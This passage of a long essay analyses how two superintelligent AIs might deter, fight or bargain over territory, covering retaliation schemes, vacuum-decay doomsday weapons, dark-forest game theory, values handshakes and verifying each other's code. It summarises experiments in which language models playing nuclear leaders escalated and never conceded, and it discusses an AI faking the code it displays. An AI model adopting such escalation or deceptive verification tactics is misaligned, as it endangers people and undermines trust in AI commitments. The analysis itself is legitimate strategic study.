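A second rival, C, makes deterrence much harder. If A cannot tell which of them attacked and picks one at random, an attack by B goes unpunished half the time, so s is halved. f also rises, because A may punish B for C's attack. A could threaten to punish both, which would restore s but raise f further. Then, if C were certain to attack eventually, B could expect the same punishment whatever it did, and A's threat would give B no reason to hold back.

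### Retaliating after the goal is lost

If B destroys the structure but some of A's weapons survive, A has no reason to use them. It wanted the structure to last, and damaging B cannot bring it back. People retaliate out of anger or to protect what they have left, but A has only the one local goal and so has neither motive. Korhonen expects the threat of retaliation to be more credible between the stars than on Earth, because the victims would have fewer inhibitions about killing another species and would not be poisoning their own planet. Fewer inhibitions would still not give A a reason to retaliate. If B knows that A has only this goal, it can expect no response, and s is close to zero however many weapons survive.

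An AI with a distributed goal would have this problem to a lesser degree. After losing one system, it would still have others to protect, and punishing B might discourage further attacks.

A can avoid the problem by acting before the attack. It could change its own goals so that it would want to retaliate, or give the weapons to a separate system built for that purpose. *Colder Wars* describes two ways of automating the response. In one, a fleet waits silently in deep space and attacks if a regular signal from home stops. In the other, a civilization constantly launches objects towards its rival on courses that will miss, and redirects them if the rival attacks.

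The objects in the second scheme already carry their energy, so they remain dangerous even if A loses its star. A small push is enough to redirect them. On a journey of 10 light years at 90% of light speed, an initial sideways push of one metre per second shifts the point of arrival by 350,000 km, almost the distance to the Moon. But B would face a permanent stream of near misses, any of which might be the start of an attack.

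Both schemes raise f as well as s. If the waiting fleet had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of losing the signal by mistake, it would have a 63% chance of at least one false start over a billion years. Long flights help here too, because a fleet with a century of travel ahead of it could turn back when the signal resumed. A would need a signal that B could not forge. Otherwise, B could destroy the structure and keep broadcasting the signal.

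Hiding the fleet from B helps it survive, but also makes the threat harder to believe, because B cannot check that the fleet exists. A could reveal a few ships and leave B to guess how many more there are. Automation may also make the threat more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them. B could respond by committing itself to ignore all such threats, so each side would have a reason to commit first.

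Payne also tested how current language models respond to nuclear threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced a move and secretly chose their real one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and use. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force but lost every match against the other two models, because they came to predict that it would hold back. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won 75% of them. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once by choice and twice because a rule that simulated accidents had escalated GPT-5.2's move. Payne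 acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The models were also playing human leaders in crises that had already begun, where threats mostly served to gain ground. The results fit the view that weapons deter only if the other side expects their owner to use them, but 21 games of this kind are weak evidence about superintelligences.

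### Last-resort weapons

A could try to make up for its small arsenal with one weapon that destroys everything. The usual candidate is vacuum decay. Current particle physics suggests that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, the vacuum is metastable, meaning it lasts for an extremely long time unless something tips a small region into the lower state. That region would grow at nearly the speed of light, and no known form of matter could survive inside it. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about a survey of physicists, mentions that someone might pursue such a weapon for defence or to gain supremacy. It compares the idea to Project Sundial, the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a doomsday bomb.

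If the weapon worked, it would do so much damage that even a tiny chance of retaliation would satisfy the first inequality. If B had 100 billion systems, s would only need to be slightly more than one in 100 billion.

Whether anyone could build it is very uncertain. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) approached 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is metastable, but seven gave 10% or less, six gave 50%, and seven gave 70% or more. Assuming that it is metastable, they gave an average chance of 18.8% that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay. This average does not match the individual answers the paper describes. Eleven respondents answered 0%, five gave at least 90%, one gave 10%, and one gave 50%, so the average must be at least 25.5%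 even if the remaining two answered 0%.

The respondents who answered 0% mostly argued that natural processes would already have triggered the decay, in the hot early universe or since, or that the energies required are too high. Those at the other extreme argued that a sufficiently determined civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. The survey can't settle the question because it had only twenty respondents, some of whom may have worried about frightening the public.

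*Destroying the universe*, an essay from 2026, looks at possible methods and reaches an overall estimate of about 25%. The energy needed could be less than a kilojoule, but a great many Higgs particles would have to converge on one point in a precisely coordinated wave, and the essay finds no reliable way to arrange this. Another possible trigger is a microscopic black hole. To make one by colliding two particles, an accelerator based on existing methods would have to be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

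Vacuum decay is a poor substitute for territory. If the weapon is possible at all, building it probably takes the resources of a galaxy, so A would have to expand first. An accident would destroy the structure along with everything else. Every other civilization within reach would have a reason to stop A before the weapon was ready. The bubble also would not destroy everything B owned, because it could not catch colony ships already travelling away at almost the same speed.

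Humans don't know whether vacuum decay is possible, but two mature superintelligences might. If they knew it was impossible, A could not bluff by threatening it, and if they knew it was possible, B might have the weapon too.

### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* popularized the idea that civilizations should hide and should destroy any others they find, because none can verify another's intentions. Changkun Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, examines this with a game between two civilizations that have located each other. A strike succeeds with probability q, and each side believes that the other will strike with probability r. A civilization that waits dies with probability r × q. If it strikes first and fails, the target strikes back, so it dies with probability (1 − q) × q. Leaving aside the cost of the weapon, striking is the safer choice when

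r > 1 − q.

If 90% of strikes succeed, a civilization should strike when it sees more than a 10% chance of attack, but if only 10% succeed, it should wait unless that chance is above 90%. Mutual restraint and mutual attack can both be stable. For players who are unsure what the other will do, Ou finds that striking is the safer choice when the success rate q is greater than (1 − π)/2, where π is the share of civilizations that would attack in any case. If π is 20%, striking is safer when more than 40% of strikes succeed.

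In this game the victim can retaliate only if the first strike fails. The result changes if the victim has a second strike, meaning hidden forces that can retaliate after a successful attack. If those forces have a chance k of destroying the attacker after a successful strike, the attacker's risk of death becomes (1 − q) × q + q × k. When k is at least q, this is no smaller than the risk of waiting for a certain attack, so striking first is never safer. A fleet like the one in *Colder Wars* could therefore keep the peace between two civilizations that could each kill the other. But one strike cannot kill B once it has spread over many systems, so A's threat would work this way only if A met B early.

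Deterrence also requires A to announce itself, but Ou shows that hiding is better than broadcasting in the game if broadcasting makes a civilization more likely to be found and destruction is bad enough. Hiding makes sense for a civilization that others might overlook, but it is of little use to A if B settles every star it reaches, because B will find A anyway. A may then do better to broadcast its warning early, since ships already on their way to attack may not receive new orders in time.

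In Liu's novels, a weak party can threaten to reveal its enemy's location so that unknown civilizations will destroy it. Navarro and Pereau's *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* analyses the strategic dilemmas in the books, and in some of its games an outsider immediately destroys any civilization whose position becomes known. A would need little more than a transmitter to make this threat, but it would not deter B if B's expansion were already visible from other galaxies.

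### Players nobody has seen

Most models of these encounters assume that each civilization knows who else is involved. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a civilization that wants to survive for as long as possible has located a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Others that the first civilization has not noticed may attack it, help it or strike the neighbour, and their behaviour may depend on what it does.

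Dam calculates how likely such intervention can be before the conclusion of a two-player analysis becomes unreliable. Let m be the extra survival time that one option offers over another when nobody else intervenes. Let a be the chance of surviving an ordinary time step, and n the number of steps after the first. The option stays better under every possible belief about the unseen civilizations only if the probability that one of them acts is no more than

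m / (m + a(n − 1)).

This limit is always below one half. In Dam's example, striking the neighbour seems an obvious choice because it is certain to keep attacking. Over three steps, striking gives an expected 2.63 steps of survival and doing neither gives 1.91, so m is 0.722. With a = 0.9 and n = 2, the limit is 0.445, and over 200 later steps it falls to 0.039. A conclusion drawn from B's behaviour alone is therefore fragile for A, which wants the structure to last indefinitely.

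The limit is low partly because it allows for the least convenient beliefs about the unseen civilizations, including that they might help A after one choice and attack it after another. Over long periods, the result also depends on the possibility of helpers that can make survival in a given step almost certain. If A had good reasons to rule these cases out, it could rely more on what it knew about B.

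Third parties can also change the outcome without deterring anyone. In another of Dam's examples, a civilization reveals itself to a weak attacker by striking, and the weak attacker reaches it first. A stronger attacker, which has nothing to fear from the civilization, then expects to find less there and goes elsewhere. Dam calls this displacement. The civilization survives for an expected 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had not struck. Dam does not recommend any of the three options in general. Unseen civilizations make it riskier for B to attack, but they also make A less certain that showing its strength will protect it.

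### Collective defence

Korhonen expects witnesses to be dangerous to an aggressor. A civilization that sees an unprovoked attack learns that the attacker is willing to strike first, and may decide to destroy the attacker before becoming the next victim. The most likely witnesses are relatives of the victim or the attacker, such as colonies. They could rarely save the victim, because news of the attack and any help would travel no faster than light, but fear of their revenge might deter the attack.

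Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, extends this to a galaxy with a cooperative network of civilizations. In this picture, cooperative civilizations outcompete hostile ones and become the majority because they defend each other. They don't need standing weapons, since they can build them when a hostile neighbour appears. If A could join such a network, it would have the protection of many systems while holding only one.

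Korhonen cites simulations in which peaceful but vigilant states do better in the long run, and argues that long flight times make it unnecessary to keep forces on alert. Borisenko overstates this, crediting Korhonen with having shown that collective defence is advantageous and needs no standing weapons. Neither explains why every member would do its share. A civilization that attacks the aggressor risks retaliation, while all its neighbours benefit, so each would prefer to leave the job to another. Navarro and Pereau apply this problem, known as the volunteer's dilemma, to strikes between civilizations.

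The value of collective defence also depends on how close together civilizations are. Borisenko expects another civilization within 100 light years of Earth. A network that dense could respond to an attack within a few centuries. It would also give A a reason not to expand, because Borisenko expects the cooperative majority to treat self-replicating probes as a hostile act and destroy them. Hanson and colleagues instead estimate that expanding civilizations start hundreds of millions to billions of light years apart. News of B's attack might then take hundreds of millions of years to reach anyone who could punish it, and B could use that time to prepare.

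## Why would two superintelligences divide territory instead of fighting?

Deterrence works only by threatening B with losses, but a bargain can also leave B better off than an attack would, even if the two sides want the same territory for incompatible purposes. War destroys things that either side could have used, so there is usually some division that both would have preferred to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon made this the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, why don't they agree on such a division instead?

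### The bargaining range

Suppose for the moment that A has a distributed goal, and that A and B each want as much as possible of a region whose total value is 1. If they fight, A wins the whole region with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units. From war, A can therefore expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a,

and B can expect 1 − p − b. Now consider a deal that gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers the deal to war if x > p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − b, which is the same as x < p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war whenever

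p − a < x < p + b.

This is the bargaining range. Its width, a + b, equals what the war would waste, so the range exists as long as fighting wastes something.

If A has a 40% chance of winning the region and war would leave each side worse off by 10% of the region's value, A expects 30% of that value from war and B expects 50%. A would accept any share above 30%, and B would let A have any share below 50%. If A takes 40% and B takes 60%, each gets 10% of the region's value more than it would expect from fighting.

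Fearon makes three assumptions. Both sides know that there is a true probability p that one of them would win, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither prefers to gamble, so each values half the region for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. They can also divide the region as finely as they like. Beyond these assumptions, the two sides must be honest enough about their strength to find a deal and trustworthy enough to keep it.

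Fearon measures costs relative to what is at stake, so the same war has a much higher cost when the prize is one star than when it is a million galaxies. If Millidge is right that attackers have to spend far more than defenders, the range could be wide. Raising B's cost to 0.3 in the example would make B willing to concede up to 0.7. A range exists even when the winner is predictable. If A is certain to lose, p is zero, but B would still do better conceding any share smaller than b than fighting.

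The parties will probably already hold some territory when they meet. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from war than it has now. With the numbers above, any border that gives A between 0.3 and 0.5 leaves both sides satisfied. If A held only 0.2, it would rather fight, and B would do better to give A another 0.1 than to go to war.

### How they could settle on one border

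Within the bargaining range, more for A means less for B. Each side knows the other would rather give way a little than fight, so each has a reason to hold out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often settle such contests at a focal point, an outcome so conspicuous that each side expects the other to expect it.

Schelling tried this on an informal sample of people with a map. Each player commanded an army and had to choose a line for it to occupy, without communicating with the opposing commander. If the lines overlapped or left a sizeable gap, the armies would clash. Twenty-eight players drew their line exactly along the map's river, while the other 15 drew 14 different lines. The map also had several roads, but none stood out. In another game, two players each claimed a share of $100 and got what they claimed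 if the two claims totaled no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50.

Schelling thought that focal points also matter when the parties can talk. An army that retreats to a river can stop there without appearing ready to retreat further. A negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can hold there, but one who comes down to 49% will seem likely to concede more. A and B could talk, but only slowly. If their frontiers met 100 million light years from A's home, A's probes would have to wait 200 million years for an answer from home, so they would need to bring a rule for borders with them.

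A focal point is useful only if it lies within the range. An equal split is an obvious focal point, but in the example it would give A 0.5, the top of the range, so B would gain nothing by avoiding war. If A's chance of winning fell to 35%, the top of the range would fall to 0.45, and B would rather fight than accept half. A split in proportion to each side's chance of winning is always in the range, because p lies between p − a and p + b, but the two sides have to agree on those chances.

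### Borders that strangers could recognize

Different observers find different things conspicuous. Schelling remarks that people lost on a circular plain might all go to the centre, but only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. A and B would have no common culture, so they might not find the same things conspicuous.

Astronomers searching for alien signals have the same difficulty, since they must guess where, when and at what frequency aliens would transmit. In *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point*, Gerrard and Sheikh (2026) describe their search of the point in the sky opposite the Sun, chosen because anyone there would see the Earth cross the Sun's face at that moment. They explain that such a meeting point works only if both sides find the same features prominent and each knows what the other knows. *Search for Galactic Civilizations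 Using Historical Supernovae* (2021) looks for uniqueness, symmetry and geometrical configuration. *A Dual-Burst Geometrical Prescription for Concurrent Signaling* (2026) recommends simple, reproducible rules tied to conspicuous astronomical events or symmetrical shapes.

Even civilizations that know the same physics could make different choices. The physicist Max Planck thought that units based on constants of nature would be meaningful to "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures", and Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, uses them to propose search frequencies. But Wright points out that these frequencies change if the aliens write Planck's constant without dividing by 2π, or start from the electric charge of a quark instead of an electron. Gerrard and Sheikh's survey, about 12% complete in September 2026, has found 25 signals that they plan to check again.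 Until somebody confirms a message, all of these rules are human guesses about what aliens would find obvious.

The line where the two frontiers meet is probably the easiest border for strangers to recognize, because both sides can observe it without common units or any knowledge of each other's past. The plane halfway between their homes is geometrically just as simple, but each side has to know where the other began. The two borders coincide only if both sides started at the same time and spread at the same speed. If the homes are a billion light years apart, both frontiers move at 90% of light speed, and B started 200 million years before A, then, ignoring cosmic expansion, the frontiers meet 410 million light years from A's home. Under the halfway rule, B would have to give up a strip 90 million light years deep.

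Equal shares are as ambiguous as Planck's units, because one side might count volume and the other stars, mass or usable energy. The closest thing to Schelling's river is the nearly empty space between groups of galaxies. If each group belonged entirely to one side, there would be little at the border to fight over. But there are many such gaps, so, like the roads on the map, they cannot determine a border by themselves. If the two sides' frontiers had already set a rough border, the sides could adjust it to follow nearby gaps.

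### Letting each side keep what it holds

If both sides stop where their frontiers meet, each keeps what it already has. Many animals seem to follow a similar rule, and *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) explains how it could evolve. Two animals want something worth V, and an injury in a serious fight does harm D, which is greater than V. If nothing distinguishes the two, each evolves to be ready to fight with probability V/D. With V = 1 and D = 2, each is ready to fight half the time and gains an average of 0.25 per contest.

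If owners always fight and intruders always retreat, nobody gets hurt, and an animal that is the owner in half its contests gains 0.5 on average. An intruder that breaks the rule has to fight the owner, and loses 0.5 on average instead of getting nothing. The rule is therefore stable even if owners are no stronger than intruders and value the prize no more. In that case, the opposite rule, under which owners give way, is equally stable. But if owners fight better or have more to lose, the first rule is more likely to evolve. Both would probably be true of a civilization defending galaxies full of its own industry.

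Maynard Smith and Parker report an experiment in which Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days. After two weeks, Gilbert released both on the same day, and they had a long and damaging fight, presumably because each was used to being the owner. Two superintelligences could also both consider themselves the owner of the same galaxy. If A's and B's probes reach opposite sides of it, 100,000 light years apart, within 100,000 years of each other, then under relativity, observers moving at different velocities can disagree about which arrived first. A rule that gives territory to the first to arrive would therefore also need an agreed frame of reference. Wright considers the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, the most universal basis for one.

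The analogy with animals is limited. Natural selection establishes the rule over very many contests, but A and B may meet only once and would have to work it out by reasoning. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, also shows that respect for ownership can break down among animals. An animal without a territory has almost nothing to lose by fighting to the death if territories last a long time, vacant ones are rare and only owners breed. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. A civilization that started after others had claimed every galaxy might be in that position. B would not be, because it could leave one system to A and keep all the others. But A would become a desperado if a deal gave its home to B.

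### Merging instead of dividing

Superintelligences may have an option that human states lack. If both sides could predict the result of a war, they would have little reason to fight it and could divide territory instead. In the usual example, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two meet. The paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, but both would have to make weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could destroy it, and the loser might do something desperate, such as triggering vacuum decay.

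Two superintelligences, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, could divide the universe 60 to 40. They could also do a "values handshake", in which both replace themselves with a jointly designed AI whose goal weights paperclips and thumbtacks 60 to 40.

Two AIs can produce more by merging than by dividing territory when some places suit one product more than the other. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, of which 60 can each yield two units of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and the other 40 can each yield one unit of paperclips or two of thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI gets 60 galaxies and the thumbtack AI gets 40, with the same mix in each share, they make 96 units of paperclips and 56 of thumbtacks. A merged AI could use every galaxy for the product it suits and make 120 and 80. Separate AIs could achieve the same by swapping galaxies, but they would have to negotiate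 despite light-speed delays. A merged AI would also have no internal border to guard, and it could use all its strength against a third party.

The weights need careful definition. Suppose that the merged AI maximized

0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks

and that every galaxy suited both products equally well. Each galaxy would then score higher as paperclips, so the AI would make no thumbtacks at all, and the thumbtack AI would have done better to fight. This can be avoided by maximizing a product instead:

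paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4.

If the galaxies were identical, the merged AI would use 60% of them for paperclips and 40% for thumbtacks. In this example, the weights come from each side's odds of winning a war, so they depend on how strong each side is when they meet. Merging requires more trust than agreeing on a border, because each side gives up its separate power to fight.

### A home that A cannot divide

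The range of shares that both sides would accept changes if A's goal is local. Suppose A's home lies in the disputed region, with p still 0.4 and the costs still 0.1. A would refuse any share below 0.3 if its goal were distributed, but with a local goal it would accept a billionth of the region if that billionth contained its home and the deal made the home safe, since certain survival is better than a 40% chance. The bottom of the range falls almost to zero while the top stays at 0.5, so B could keep nearly everything, although it expected only 0.5 from war. But A would refuse even 0.49 of the region if its home were in B's part.

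Bargaining is harder if B wants the home system itself. Suppose that system is the whole prize, worth 1 to each side, and the odds and costs of war are the same as before. Whichever side gets the system, the other gets nothing, which is worse than the 0.3 A expects from war or the 0.5 B expects. Both sides would still prefer to war a deal that gave A between 0.3 and 0.5 of the value and B the rest, but giving the whole system to either side can't achieve that. Splitting the structure in half wouldn't help, because A considers that as bad as losing all of it.

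B would leave the system alone without payment only if p + b were at least 1, so in this case its losses from the war would have to be at least 0.6 of the system's value. The small size of A's home doesn't guarantee this, because a small prize may also be easy to take. Millidge's intergalactic laser could get through a solar mass of shielding using less than a millionth of the energy that a Sun-like star gives off in its lifetime. If B had already built such a laser within range, it might be able to destroy the structure using resources worth much less than the star.

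Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many human wars, because states can add other things to a deal. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Similarly, A could offer B something in exchange for leaving A's home alone. B would want something worth more than half a star system. If A had a second system, it would willingly hand it over, since it needs territory beyond its home only for protection. If A had only one system, it could offer B some of the planets or starlight, but it would then have less to defend itself with.

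The parties could also draw lots. Fearon says Mafia bosses have done this to share out construction contracts. Powell shows that drawing lots always leaves a bargaining range when both sides would suffer losses in a war. If the odds match those of the war, each side has the same chance of getting the prize as it would by fighting, but avoids the losses. A's expected result rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and B's from 0.5 to 0.6.

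This helps A less than it seems to, because A's cost of war, a, may be close to zero. A does not mind losing ships or factories unless their loss endangers the structure later. If a is close to zero, a 40% chance in a draw is no better for A than a 40% chance in a war, and B would have to offer better odds, up to 50%. If A lost the draw, it would have nothing to lose by fighting anyway. Powell concludes that the real obstacle with an indivisible prize is making the loser keep its promise. Fearon's other suggestion, taking turns, would fail if B dismantled the structure on its first turn.

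A values handshake might suit A better. Count A's goal as 1 if the structure survives and 0 if it doesn't, and B's as the fraction of its possible territory that it can use. Give A's goal a weight w and B's a weight 1 − w. If one system is a fraction e of B's possible territory, the merged AI will spare A's home when

w > (1 − w) × e.

The simple weighted sum works here because A wants so little. If B could have 100 billion systems, e is one in 100 billion, and a weight of one in a billion would be more than enough. The merged AI would give up as many as 100 systems to save the structure, and would use B's resources to defend it against others, which is protection that no border could give A.

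### What a buffer zone would do

A deal that leaves A only its own system might not keep the structure safe, because an attacker at the next star could easily hit it. A might also need a buffer zone around its home where B agrees not to settle or build. The zone would have to exclude B's solar collectors as well as its weapons, since the collectors could power lasers.

A buffer zone makes A's all-or-nothing goal partly divisible. The structure either survives or doesn't, but its chance of surviving increases with the width of the zone, so A and B can bargain over the width. Suppose the structure would have a 40% chance of surviving a war but only a 30% chance of surviving with B next door. A would then rather fight than accept its own system with no buffer, and would settle only for a zone wide enough to raise the structure's chance above 40%.

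B's limit depends on what it gives up. If war would cost B as much as C star systems are worth, and B would win with probability 1 − p, then B prefers to concede a zone of N systems when

N × (1 − p) < C, or N < C/(1 − p).

With p = 0.4, a war that cost B as much as 6,000 systems would make it willing to concede up to 10,000.

Widening the zone soon requires many more stars, because the number of stars inside it increases with the cube of its radius, while A's warning of a projectile grows only in proportion to the radius. About a dozen stars lie within 10 light years of the Sun, and more than 10,000 lie within 100. Even the larger zone would contain only about a ten-millionth of the stars in a galaxy of 100 billion.

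The parties might still have trouble agreeing on a width, because there is no obvious place to stop. A light year is based on the time the Earth takes to go round the Sun, so 50 light years would not be a round number to B. The edges of A's system and galaxy are conspicuous, but the edge of the system may be too close for A, and B would have to give up 100 billion stars to stay outside the galaxy. A could instead expand pre-emptively on a small scale, by occupying the zone before B arrived and relying on the rule that each side keeps what it holds.

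## What could stop them from reaching or keeping an agreement?

Some people argue that two sufficiently rational superintelligences would never fight. War wastes resources, so on this view it happens only when the two sides disagree about who would win, which means at least one of them is wrong. Superintelligences could compare their evidence, agree on the odds and divide the region to match. If they still disagreed, they could simulate the war, or fight over 1% of the region and let the result settle the rest.

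Fearon accepts that a deal better than war almost always exists, but gives two reasons why rational states might fight anyway. Each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and may gain by hiding or misstating it. The two sides may also face a commitment problem, in which both want a deal but one would later gain by breaking it. Greater intelligence does not obviously remove either obstacle, since an agent better at detecting bluffs is probably better at bluffing too.

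Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni apply this analysis to advanced AI in a 2022 series of posts for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. They add two causes, miscoordination and a preference for conflict. In miscoordination, the sides make incompatible demands although they could have settled. A preference for conflict could arise if an AI is spiteful or enjoys taking risks, so that no peaceful outcome suits everyone. Better ways of revealing information and making binding promises would help with Fearon's two causes but would not be enough for these. A is not spiteful, but it cares little about most losses in a war, so it has less reason than most agents to avoid fighting.

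### Why each side would hide its strength

Suppose A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a region worth 1, B thinks its own chance is 70%, and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting whether or not it wins. A will refuse any share below 0.5 and B any share below 0.6, so no division satisfies both. The same is true whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined losses from fighting.

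Fearon argues that perfectly rational sides could disagree like this only if they had different information, because the same evidence should lead them to the same estimate. Minds with limited time to think might disagree even about shared evidence. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects this problem between humans and AIs because they may analyse information very differently and because a war between them would be unprecedented. Both reasons also apply to A and B.

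A can't convince B that it is strong just by saying so. If B offered more whenever A claimed to be strong, A would always make the claim, whether or not it was true, and B would learn nothing from it. B can learn from a signal only if a weaker party would hesitate to send it. Mobilizing an army is one example, but signals like that can themselves lead to war.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan was willing to compromise. It also had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe an announcement of this, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined the plan.

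B might risk war deliberately. Suppose there is a 20% chance that A is strong and would win 60% of the time, and an 80% chance that A is weak and would win 30% of the time. A strong A would accept no less than 0.5 and a weak A no less than 0.2. If B offers 0.5, it avoids war and keeps 0.5. If B offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when A is weak and expects 0.3 from war when A is strong, for an average of 0.7. B does better with the low offer, even though it carries a 20% chance of war. B would make the safe offer only if the chance that A is strong were above 60%.

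### Programs that read each other's code

AIs might be able to make promises that humans cannot, because they are programs that other programs can read. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a solution that Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and the programs can read each other. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

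That works only between exact copies, which two civilizations are unlikely to write by chance. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what that program does when facing it. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, until one simulation cooperates without simulating further. If ε is 1%, this takes about 100 levels on average. Each level above then copies the one below, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 99% of the time.

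### Revealing strength without revealing weakness

These programs deal with broken promises but not with secrets. A side may have good reason to refuse inspection even when inspectors would confirm its strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could get a better offer by proving its army's strength, but has a weak point in one of two places. Its neighbour would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point but lose even more by attacking the other place, so it does not attack without knowing which is which. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point. The strong country may therefore keep them out, receive a low offer and go to war.

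Inspections could expose A to attack too. Its structure is safest from distant lasers when B cannot predict where it will be, and its spare factories survive by staying hidden. Inspectors counting A's weapons might learn where the structure will be and where the factories are.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. Each side submits a device that reads the other side's device before revealing anything. A's device would show B the state of A's defences only if B's device was bound to reveal B's own secrets and carry out the agreed deal. Otherwise, A's device would reveal nothing and punish B.

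They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others did their best to punish it. An outcome is supported if no side could gain by changing only its own device. These outcomes include deals that waste nothing. In earlier work by Forges, players could not prove what they knew, so a deal also had to leave nobody with a reason to lie about their private information. Conditional disclosure removes that restriction because the others act only on information they have verified.

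The proof has demanding assumptions:

- Both sides start with the same probabilities for what the other might be hiding.
- A side can refuse to disclose something, but cannot disclose anything false.
- The devices really do bind their owners.
- Both sides can observe a random signal that they trust, which could come from nature.

DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an ideal that neither human institutions nor current AI systems can meet. The result also shows only that a good deal can be stable. Many different deals would be stable, so A and B would still have to choose one.

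Their practical version extends Oesterheld's program. It cooperates with any program that would reveal its secrets and cooperate in return, so the two sides don't need identical code. The small chance of unconditional cooperation leaves it slightly open to exploitation. A cheat could gain at most

u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff in the game. With ε at 1%, that is about 2% of u.

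### Is the code on display the code in control?

DiGiovanni and Clifton note that each side must show that the code it has shared actually governs its behaviour, which is difficult because a fake program can pass every test. Anyone who reads the whole program may also find private information in it. They suggest keeping the strategy and the secrets in separate modules. Alternatively, both AIs could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could read each other completely but report only what their devices allowed. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents.

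The box protects secrets, but it doesn't show that the copy inside matches the AI outside. A could send a peaceful copy while running something else, or keep a second AI on a switched-off computer. A digital signature would prove who sent the copy, but not what the sender was running. A trusted host could check the hardware, but A and B may not have one. Superintelligences might invent better methods of both verification and deception, and there is no good evidence about whether the verification would catch the deception.

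Even if A and B showed each other their real code, they might not be able to understand it. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that AIs trained independently on Earth would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated, and the developers of A and B would never have met.

If both sides built a joint successor, as in the values handshake, each could watch its construction and would not have to trust a finished program. They would then have to hand over their fleets and factories, and each would have to check that the other had kept nothing back. B can verify A's promises far more easily than A can verify B's, although B is better able to profit from breaking its promises. Light crosses A's planetary system in hours, while inspecting a galaxy like the Milky Way would take at least 100,000 years, and the places inspected first could have changed by the end.

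A is therefore safer with terms it can check from outside, without reading B's code. If B promised not to settle within 50 light years, A could watch the zone with telescopes and treat any large new source of heat as a warning. B could hide a few cold weapons there, but the power supply for a large laser would be harder to hide.

### When one side grows and the other does not

Perfect information would not guarantee peace. Powell points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's strength well. More information can make war more likely. As Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, it became more certain that it would rather fight than satisfy them.

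Powell's explanation for many such wars is a coming change in relative power. Suppose for now that A, like B, wants as much as it can get, and that B is growing while A is not. The benefits they can share are worth 1 in the present and 10 in the future. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on. A has a 50% chance of winning today, but its chance will soon fall to 30%. If A fights now, it expects

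0.5 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 = 5.4.

B would like to buy A off. It can give A all the present benefits, worth 1. In the future, though, B will have to offer only as much as A could get by fighting then:

0.3 × 10 − 0.1 = 2.9.

Peace is therefore worth at most 3.9 to A, and A attacks. Both sides would have preferred to split the 11 equally, at 5.5 each. But A would receive only 1 now and would depend on B to hand over the other 4.5 later, when B could avoid an attack by giving only 2.9.

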